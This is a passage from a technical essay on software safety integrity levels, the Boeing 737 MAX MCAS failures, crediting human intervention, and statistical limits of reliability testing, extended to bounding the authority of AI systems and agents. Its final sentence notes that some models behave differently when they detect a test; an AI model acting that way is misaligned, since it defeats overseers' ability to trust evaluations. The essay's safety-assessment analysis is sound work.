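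The standards still treat more rigorous development as suitable where failures must be rarer, which Rushby calls a conundrum. DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, required more evidence of correctness at higher levels, but contained no argument for why this should reduce failures by a particular amount.

### Whether more rigour means fewer failures

Critics have long argued that the reduction in risk is an assumption. Redmill attributed the choice of methods for each SIL to value judgements. In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) asked how much evidence existed that risk really varied with the level, and discussed the advantages of judging software by evidence about the product. In *Issues in Safety Assurance*, Thomas (2003) called for SILs to be abolished. In his view, impossible numerical targets led engineers to concentrate on satisfying the standard and neglect the system's safety.

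Thomas relied on a study in which German and Mooney used static analysis (automated examination of code without running it) on avionics software developed to DO-178B levels A and B. They found no significant difference in anomaly rates between the two levels. The rate varied far more by programming language, from one anomaly per 6–60 lines of C to one per 250 lines of SPARK, a language designed for rigorous checking. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications.

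The study compared only levels A and B, so it is a narrow test of the whole scale. By Rushby's count, DO-178B had 66 objectives at level A and 65 at level B, so the two groups of developers had done much the same work. A comparison with level D, which had 28, would have been more informative. An anomaly in code is also different from a failure in flight. Still, the study suggests that the extra demands of level A made little difference to the mistakes left in the code. This supports Thomas's argument that developers should use effective methods at every level, especially as he cites projects in which those methods also saved money.

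Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, argued that there was no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to the target failure rates. He gave figures from a project with 200,000 lines of new code and a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. He then applied a formula for the worst-case failure rate, assuming that developers fix each fault after it first causes a failure:

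Failure rate ≤ remaining faults ÷ (2.718 × hours of testing)

After 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gave an upper limit of one dangerous failure every 1,440 hours if two faults remained, or one every 2,880 hours if one remained. SIL 1 permits no more than one every 100,000 hours. The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the formula may have been pessimistic, but 3,000 hours is far too short to show that the system met SIL 1. Other safeguards made the system acceptable anyway.

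Two teams could follow the same table of methods with equal care and produce software with very different failure rates if their programs differed in size. Bishop calculated that the same process might meet the SIL 1 target for a program of 10,000 lines, because a shorter program would contain fewer faults.

Defenders of DO-178B can point to its record. When Rushby wrote, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error, although there had been one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. He reported that essentially all known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors, so DO-178B seemed to work well against coding mistakes. German and Mooney's findings are compatible with this if nearly all the anomalies they found were harmless in use.

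Railway records allow a rough numerical check. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) estimated that SIL 4 signalling equipment had operated for 710 million hours without causing an accident. If it had caused one, the rate would be about 1.4 accidents per billion hours, but most unsafe failures do not end in an accident. In Britain, trains had passed danger signals in potentially dangerous circumstances about 500 times for every resulting accident. Short therefore assumed that signalling equipment failed unsafely 100 to 1,000 times as often as it caused accidents, which gives a rate between one unsafe failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours.

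That estimate falls in the SIL 2 band. Short did not conclude that the equipment had missed its target, because he lacked data on much of the equipment in service. With a speculative allowance for the missing equipment, the estimate improved to about one unsafe failure in 100 million hours, at the edge of SIL 4. He also cites Shooman's 1996 analysis of US aviation databases, which suggested fewer than one failure in 10 million hours for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. These rates are very low, but they are far from proving that the software meets the most demanding target in either industry, and neither estimate compares one level with another.

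Rushby also offers a theory of why rigour might reduce failures, building on earlier work by Littlewood and others. Software is "perfect" in this sense if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. This is stricter than matching the written requirements, because those may be wrong. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but careful development can make it more likely. Since perfect software never fails:

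Probability of failure ≤ probability that the software is imperfect × probability that it fails if imperfect

According to Rushby, nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect and typically require enough testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If they accepted that good development reduced the chance of imperfection to 1 in 10, testing would only have to show a failure rate of 1 in 100. Aircraft certifiers instead assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely entirely on making imperfection unlikely.

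The theory gives a reason to expect better results from stricter work, but it does not show how much each level adds. Rushby doubted that level A reduced the chance of imperfection to one in a billion. He guessed from known incidents that recent aircraft software failed about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If extensive testing of whole aircraft had already reduced imperfect software's chance of failure to 1 in 1,000, level A might have reduced the chance of imperfection to only about 1 in 10,000. He also thought that experienced companies, cautious design changes and thorough accident investigations might explain part of the safety record.

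Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, later exposed a limit of the process. An automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) includes the crashes among failures in which components can work as required but interact dangerously. The software did what its requirements specified, so further checks of the code against those requirements would not have revealed the danger.

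The critics' central question remains open because companies rarely publish the internal data needed to compare levels. Redmill would keep SILs as targets and examine the evidence behind every claim to have met one. Thomas would accept only an independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing, unless the main parties explicitly agreed to weaker evidence. He recognised that even a huge amount of testing was unlikely to show a rate better than one failure in 10,000 hours, which is ten times the highest PFH that SIL 1 allows. He therefore also proposed relaxing the targets, since most failures do not cause accidents.

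## How human control and software authority change the required level

Analysts who set an assurance level often assume that a person will step in if the machine fails. They count that person as a safeguard, like a relief valve on a pressure vessel, and require a lower assurance level for the machine. Whether the lower level is justified depends on what the person can do in the time available.

### Drivers and operators as safeguards

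The automotive procedure accounts for human intervention through the controllability rating. Suppose a fault in a steering-assistance motor pulls a car towards oncoming traffic. A head-on collision could kill (S3), and most drivers meet oncoming traffic on almost every drive (E4). Given those ratings, the function needs ASIL D if fewer than 90% of drivers could prevent the collision (C3), but only ASIL B if at least 99% could (C1).

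Moving from ASIL D to ASIL B saves a lot of work. At ASIL B, the usual limit on random hardware failures is ten times looser, and ISO 26262 does not highly recommend MC/DC for unit tests, as it does at ASIL D. Designers can qualify for the lower level by fitting a steering motor too weak to overpower the driver's grip.

Process engineers give credit for human action too, but they commonly cap it. If an alarm tells an operator to shut off the gas by hand, they assume that the operator will fail at least 1 time in 10, however good the training. For the pressure vessel, the calculation becomes:

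- Bursts per year without the trip: 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0002
- Highest acceptable failure probability for the trip: 0.000001 ÷ 0.0002 = 0.005

With the operator, the trip needs SIL 2 instead of SIL 3. If the company could claim that its operators failed only 1 time in 1,000, the trip's acceptable failure probability would rise to 0.5, and the vessel would hardly need a trip. The cap on claimed operator reliability prevents the company from relying on an optimistic guess about its operators instead of the trip.

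Even the tenfold credit has conditions. An alarm from the ordinary control system would get no credit, because faults in that system push this vessel past its limit and might disable the alarm too. The operator also needs enough time to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and reach a valve that still works.

A C1 rating gives drivers more credit than the cap gives plant operators. It lowers the requirement by two levels, on the assumption that as few as 1 driver in 100 will fail. One possible justification is that drivers practice steering and braking all the time, whereas an operator may see a particular alarm once in several years.

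### When the driver no longer watches

The steering fault is rated C1 only if the driver is watching the road. Some automated cars allow the driver to read or watch a film until the car signals for help. A driver looking at a screen could not correct the same fault in the same motor within a second or two. Analysts would have to rate it C3, which would raise the requirement from ASIL B to ASIL D.

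A manufacturer therefore can't turn a supervised system into an unsupervised one and keep the old level. It has to produce the evidence for ASIL D or add another safeguard, such as a second steering system that holds the lane until the driver is ready. If the car has no driver, only people outside it can still avoid the harm, such as a pedestrian who steps aside.

The controllability rating is hardest to justify when the driver is supposed to watch but has little to do. As the automation improves, drivers intervene less often and can more easily stop paying attention. The controllability classes depend on what drivers can usually do, so an instruction in the owner's manual to stay alert is weak evidence for C1. Trials with ordinary drivers who do not expect a fault would be much stronger evidence.

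### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, analysts may classify the severity of a malfunction as major rather than catastrophic if they expect the pilots to cope with it. Boeing's classification of MCAS, the automatic function involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, depended on a judgement about how pilots would respond.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing found early in the design that they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger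 it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

Boeing first designed MCAS for higher speeds and limited it to roughly 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. In March 2016 the company decided to change MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. The new limit was 2.5 degrees, about four times the original, according to AirInsight, an aviation news site that summarised the Indonesian investigation. This limit applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate again after the pilots responded, so there was no fixed limit on the total nose-down movement it could command during a flight.

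Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, even at maximum authority. NTSB investigators learned that Boeing had relied on several assumptions about the pilots, which it used for all its models and which were consistent with FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily notice the moving trim wheel, the heavier controls or the change in flight path.
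- They could return to level flight with the control column alone or with the trim switches, without exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the column.
- If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure they had memorised, which includes switching off the electric trim.

Boeing also followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

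Accounts of the tests behind the classification differ. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, found that Boeing had considered only three seconds of MCAS movement, up to 0.81 degrees, and had not considered repeated activations. The finding is quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Boeing, however, told the NTSB that pilots in its simulator had faced MCAS at full authority. The difference matters because a full movement of 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds at that rate, and flight recorders on the two aircraft that crashed showed first activations of ten and nine seconds.

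The simulator tests had another gap, which the NTSB regarded as central. Boeing's engineers moved the simulated stabilizer directly and watched how pilots responded. They did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which would have set off other warnings at the same time, so the pilots faced a single problem with clear symptoms.

### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's, and the first officer had to ask air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They extended the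 flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them. MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The pilots countered every activation but did not fully correct the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They noticed the automatic movement, and the captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The flight shows that pilots could survive the malfunction, but classifying the malfunction as major required much more than occasional success.

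After the first crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision describing the effects of a faulty sensor and instructing pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed four months later, on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. Recorder data suggest that the crew switched off the electric trim, but only after MCAS had activated twice. The aircraft was still out of balance, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, they appear to have switched the trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* states that the crew eventually could not oppose the movement.

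The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. The Indonesian investigators, as quoted by AirlineRatings, found that the assumptions about crew response were "incorrect and inconsistent" with the major classification.

The FAA does not allow a single failure to lead to a catastrophic condition, so if Boeing had classed the malfunction as catastrophic, it could not have let one sensor trigger MCAS. That requirement would have protected the pilots, but it did not apply because Boeing counted on them to handle the malfunction and classed it as less severe.

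### What a reassessment rule would have caught

A rule requiring developers to repeat the hazard assessment whenever a function gains authority might have made no difference on its own. The NTSB notes that Boeing did re-evaluate the hazards after the March 2016 change. Pilots tried the revised function in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the classification.

The rule would have needed to specify what a new assessment must include. If engineers had fed the simulator a false sensor reading and let MCAS act as often as its design allowed, the pilots would have faced the column shaker, the conflicting instruments and the repeated movements together. The NTSB later recommended something similar, asking the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The FAA and industry had already called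 the existing methods unsatisfactory in a joint study in 2002.

A rule could also have required Boeing to send the new limit to FAA specialists. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* cites a review by several countries' aviation authorities, which found that Boeing's certification documents would not have made FAA technical staff aware of the limits of MCAS's authority. The reviewers believed that fully informed staff would probably have opened a formal inquiry into this unusual use of the stabilizer, and that the inquiry would likely have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column. They made this judgement in hindsight, but specialists could have found the danger by comparing the two surfaces.

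Developers may have reasons to understate an increase in a system's authority. The House Transportation Committee quotes minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact" and planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim function. Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS and that its employees had repeatedly named it to regulators and called it new. Whichever account is fairer, a reassessment rule would be harder to avoid if it depended on a measurement, such as degrees of stabilizer movement, rather than on whether a function counts as new.

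Boeing's eventual redesign reduced MCAS's authority. Citing an FAA official, Shepardson (2019) reported that MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* adds that pilots would always be able to override it with the control column. The sensors on both accident flights disagreed by far more than 5.5 degrees, so the sensor comparison alone would have kept MCAS inactive.

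### Control categories in MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets out how to decide how much checking software needs in weapons, vehicles and other defence systems. Engineers combine the severity of the possible accident with the degree of control the software has, because they can rarely estimate how likely software is to fail.

Severity has four categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could cause lost working days, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything smaller is negligible.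 Unlike the automotive scale, this one counts financial losses, such as those caused by software that empties a bank account.

Analysts then place the software in one of five control categories.

- **Category 1, autonomous.** The software controls hardware that could cause an accident, and there is no planned way for anyone or anything else to detect a fault and intervene safely.
- **Category 2, semi-autonomous.** The software controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. This category also includes displays that tell an operator to take a set action immediately, if a wrong or late display would allow an accident.
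- **Category 3, redundant fault tolerant.** The software issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, and redundant, independent mechanisms protect against each hazardous condition. Software that supplies information for critical decisions also belongs here if it has similar protection.
- **Category 4, influential.** The software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident.
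- **Category 5, no safety impact.** The software neither controls hardware that matters to safety nor supplies information that does.

Software that only displays information can therefore fall into category 2, 3 or 4, depending on how much people rely on it. Software does not fit the definition of category 3 if there are no independent protections, even if an operator must confirm every command.

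The matrix combines the two inputs into a software criticality index, with 1 the most demanding.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a level of rigour, the minimum work developers must do to find out how the software could contribute to an accident.

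| Index | Analysis | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, specific to safety |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, specific to safety |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, specific to safety |
| 4 | None | Specific to safety |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm that the software has no safety role | None |

These descriptions are much shorter than DO-178C's lists of objectives. Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) has a more detailed table of tasks, which a project may adapt if the buyer and the developer both approve. The abstract of *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) still describes MIL-STD-882E as doing little to define the specific measures each risk requires, and proposes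 using ISO 26262 alongside it.

Human control lowers the required level less under the matrix than under ISO 26262. If an accident could kill, allowing time for independent mechanisms to intervene moves the software from category 1 to category 2, but the index stays at 1. It changes to 2, which is less strict, only at category 3. The standard also ranks training and procedures as the least effective way to reduce a risk. For catastrophic or critical hazards, it advises against relying only on training, procedures, warning signs and protective equipment.

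The military standard did not apply to the 737 MAX, but analysts using its matrix would have treated the pilots differently. If they thought the pilots had time to stop MCAS, they might have put the function in category 2, and otherwise in category 1. Either category would have led to index 1 if they judged severity by the crash that could follow, so confidence in the crew would not have reduced the work. Index 1 also includes analysis of the requirements, where the fault in MCAS lay, although analysts could still have made the same assumptions about pilots there.

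Developers who skip the required work may still be allowed to use the software. The standard requires them to record a high risk if the missing work is for index 1, a serious risk for index 2, a medium risk for index 3 and a low risk for index 4. The programme manager can then pay for the missing work or ask the appropriate authority to accept the risk. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. Engineers can be stricter when they calculate how failures combine. Under a military handbook cited in a conference presentation from NDIA, a US defence industry association, they should assume software always fails unless they have analysis or other grounds for confidence in it.

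### Revisions and guidance for AI

The software tables date from 2012. The Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) was still the current version in June 2026. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes its amendments, which mainly concern harm to civilians and do not change the software tables. A working group then looked for wider problems and found 62 gaps, according to DeLuca and Vega (2024) in *MIL-STD-882E*. They reported that the Air Force would prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, if senior officials approved a revision.

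Army safety staff expect that edition to cover AI. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) also describes work on a separate regulation for Army aviation and missile software. The planned changes for AI affect the whole process, including how analysts judge severity and control authority. The briefing divides AI systems into six grades, from tools that assist a person to systems whose decisions nobody can override. The Army office expected to receive applications for every grade except the last.

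The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) refers readers to MIL-STD-882E for safety engineering and adds that assessors must consider the operator's workload, training and fatigue, and how quickly people must respond when safety depends on them. The control categories assume that operators can respond as needed, so this assessment could show that a system assigned to category 2 belongs in category 1.

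### Reading the matrix backwards

Under *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), analysts start with a hazard, determine how much control the software has, and then look up the required work in a matrix. Someone deciding how much authority to give an AI system could use the same matrix in reverse, starting with the hazard's severity and the work the developers have completed, then looking up which control categories are still available. This reversed procedure is an inference from the matrix and does not appear in the standard.

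| Work completed | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work for index 1 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| All work for index 2 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| All work for index 3 | 4 and 5 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| All work for index 4 | 5 only | 4 and 5 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

Suppose the Army wants a learned system to drive a forklift in a warehouse. The forklift could crush a worker, so the severity is catastrophic. The developers have analysed the system's requirements and architecture and carried out in-depth safety testing, but they have not managed to analyse the trained model's internal design usefully. They have therefore completed the work for index 3, so the system can be used only in categories 4 and 5.

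In category 4, the system could suggest routes to a human driver who can operate the forklift safely without them. It could not steer, even if a supervisor approved each movement. Steering with approval falls in category 3, which requires the missing design analysis as well as independent protections, such as a separate sensor that stops the forklift when someone is near.

The Army could give the system more authority by completing the analysis or by reducing the harm it could do. A small cart might be too light and slow to cause anything worse than an injury that keeps someone off work for a few days. The severity would then be marginal, and the existing evidence would be enough for category 1, which would let the system drive the cart by itself.

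The reversed table sets an upper limit on authority but does not show that a system is safe. The tasks are a minimum, and completing them may reveal a hazard that rules out the use. The table is also stricter than the standard in one respect, because the standard would let an official accept a serious risk and allow the forklift to operate in category 3 without the design analysis. A buyer who wanted firm limits would have to remove that option or restrict who could use it.

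The answer also holds only while the control category is accurate. If warehouse staff switched off the separate sensor because it stopped the forklift too often, a system approved for category 3 would no longer meet that category's definition, even though its software had not changed. The 2018 implementation guide includes a task for assessing all proposed changes and their effects on operation. In a reversed scheme, that assessment would have to cover changes in how people use and supervise the system as well as changes to its code.

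## What testing and operating history can show about failure rates

The developers of the warehouse forklift could not usefully analyse the inside of their trained model, but they could run it for thousands of hours and count its dangerous mistakes. Such a count measures how often a system fails, which the standards' lists of development methods cannot do. The lowest failure rate it can establish depends mainly on how long the system has run.

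Software can have a failure rate even though its failures are systematic. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, attribute the randomness to the program's surroundings, which supply an unpredictable sequence of inputs. A trained model that no longer changes can have a failure rate for the same reason.

### The basic bound

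Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If testers see no failures, they can rule out any rate so high that a clean run would have been very unlikely. The usual convention sets "very unlikely" at 5%:

- e^(−λt) = 0.05
- λ = 2.996 ÷ t, or about 3 ÷ t

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 failures per 1,000 hours. Lowering that bound to one failure in a billion hours, the aviation target for catastrophic conditions, would take about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or 340,000 years.

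For a function that acts only on demand, such as the pressure trip, testers count demands instead of hours. If the trip fails with probability p each time, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To show a PFD of 1 in 1,000 or better with 99% confidence, testers need about 4,600 trials without a failure, because that is when 0.999^n falls to 0.01. The table gives the failure-free evidence needed for the least demanding end of each SIL band.

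| SIL | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 44 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 2 | 299 | 459 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 30 million | 46 million |
| 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 300 million | 460 million |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" in a bound means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound. Acceptable systems can also fail the test. A system that exactly meets its target has only a 5% chance of passing without a failure, and one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. If a single failure occurs, the test must run about 58% longer to support the same bound.

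### Conditions for using the bound

The trials must be independent. If technicians test a trip 4,600 times in one afternoon, at one temperature and with one batch of gas, they have mostly repeated the same trial. The checks a driving system makes for danger many times a second aren't independent either, because each moment closely resembles the one before. Failures may also cluster. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a run of consecutive failures increases the amount of further testing an assessor should require.

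Test inputs must also match those of real use, in kind and in frequency. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the same operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so testers could not use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

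The system must stay the same throughout. Even a repair breaks this condition, because fixing one fault may introduce another, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be.

Finally, someone must notice the failures, which can be difficult even with complete recordings. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can stop a self-driving car from carrying out a planned manoeuvre. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. To find out, analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on how they model other road users. Logs that record a failure without its type are also a problem, because a missed danger and a false alarm have different consequences. Salako and Muhammad found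 that assessors who used such logs could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they tried to be cautious.

### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli thought costs would rarely allow more than ten copies.

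One possible shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to less than 0.001 by the sixth entry in the record. If the trend continued, programmers would reach the flight target after removing 23 faults, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

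Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, leaving those that rarely cause them. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao and colleagues similarly reject the idea that companies can base safety claims for driverless cars on the falling rate at which human drivers have to take over.

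Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and did so independently, two would very rarely fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Shared failures can also matter when they are too rare for testing to detect. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no shared failures, yet the system would fail hundreds of times as often as it would if the versions failed independently.

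Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit from a different direction. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge:

Probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would need to have seen a billion already. A good record on earlier projects helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, similar reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of failure is large for a system that could kill hundreds of people.

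The aviation target is still useful despite these limits. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system fails on average once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of experiencing that failure in 30 years. Such a low rate is a reasonable requirement when each aircraft has many critical systems. However, the calculation implies that the fleet would fly only about 100 million hours in that time. Even if it retired without a single failure, it would have supplied only about a thirtieth of the evidence needed to show that it had met the target.

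These limits don't rule out building such systems. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, based on records from many installations. But that evidence came after people already depended on the switches, and a regulator has to decide whether to allow a new system before such evidence exists.

The argument is weaker for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from over a million years to about 16 months. They doubted that many real-time systems were like this, but an AI agent that answers a few requests a day may be. Developers can also run thousands of copies of such an agent at once. The harder task is producing enough realistic requests and judging every result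 correctly.

### What earlier evidence adds

Assessors rarely start from complete ignorance. They may know that engineers checked a simple emergency-stop system thoroughly, or that similar products have worked well. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify such detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that assessors can defend, and finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with them.

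Zhao and colleagues applied it to driverless cars. In 2013 American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so under the basic bound a driverless car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. Suppose assessors are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The method assigns the other 10% to the least favorable case, in which the car's fatality rate is just above the acceptable limit.

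A car 100 times safer than human drivers would have a 99% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, and the barely unacceptable car would have a 47% chance. After 69 million such miles, the assessors' confidence becomes:

(0.9 × 0.99) ÷ (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) = 0.95

The earlier evidence cuts the required distance by three quarters. If the assessors had begun with only 10% confidence, they would have needed 476 million miles, more than the basic bound requires. A strong starting belief can also increase the required distance when the results contradict it. Zhao and colleagues calculated that showing cars were 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths would take 79 billion miles with the 90% starting belief, compared with 5 billion by the classical method.

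The starting belief therefore needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this justification could come from simple safety systems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. A starting belief about the learned part would be much harder to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that high assurance requires thoroughly understanding a system's design, which they consider infeasible for machine learning because developers arrive at its inner workings by experiment.

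Assessors also have to match the calculation to the decision. A set of probabilities that gives the least favourable result for one measure may give too optimistic a result for another, such as the chance of operating for the next year without a failure. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the least favourable case for future failure-free operation. This measure suits gradual deployment. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and others in which a company starts with a small fleet and expands it as safe operation improves the prediction for the next period. The same approach could govern an AI system's authority, with each extension limited to the risk that the existing record can justify.

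### Proven in use

IEC 61508 allows operating history to replace some of the prescribed development work if an element is "proven in use". A manufacturer might use this route for a controller it had sold for years before anyone wanted it in a safety function. The controller must have a clearly specified and restricted function. Its earlier conditions of use must be the same as or close to the new ones, and further analysis and testing must cover any differences. The manufacturer must also show that users would have detected and reported dangerous failures.

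The standard's statistical guidance for software uses the same arithmetic as the table above. SIL 1 needs 300,000 failure-free hours at 95% confidence, which 35 devices would accumulate in a year. For SIL 4, Braband and Schäbe put the figure at 300 million hours in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and note that such totals are hard to reach in practice.

A large total of operating hours may still be the wrong kind of evidence. A controller that has run for 50 million hours at steady load may have been through few start-ups, and hours with a function switched off do not count towards that function's record. A general-purpose AI model has a very large operating history, but it fails the first condition because its function is neither restricted nor fully specified. A developer would have a better case for a model that did one narrow job, such as recognising a person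 in front of a forklift, in unchanging conditions.

### Ten thousand tasks without a dangerous error

Test results within the PFD band for SIL 3 don't make an AI agent a SIL 3 function. For example, if a company tests an agent on 10,000 tasks and finds no dangerous errors, the 95% upper bound on its dangerous error rate is about 3 in 10,000, which is inside that band.

The PFD bands apply to functions that face less than about one demand a year. An agent that completed one task an hour and made a dangerous error in 3 of every 10,000 tasks would make one about every 3,300 hours, which is 30 times as often as SIL 1 allows for a function in continuous use. At the same error rate, an agent that completed 1,000 tasks a day would make one every three or four days.

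The company may also have less evidence than the number of tasks suggests. If it wrote 500 tasks and produced 20 variations of each, all the variations of a task might succeed or fail together. In the worst case, it would have only 500 independent trials and a bound of 6 in 1,000, which is in the SIL 2 band. If its graders also missed half of all dangerous errors, the bound would double. Real users will also bring tasks that the company did not think of, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

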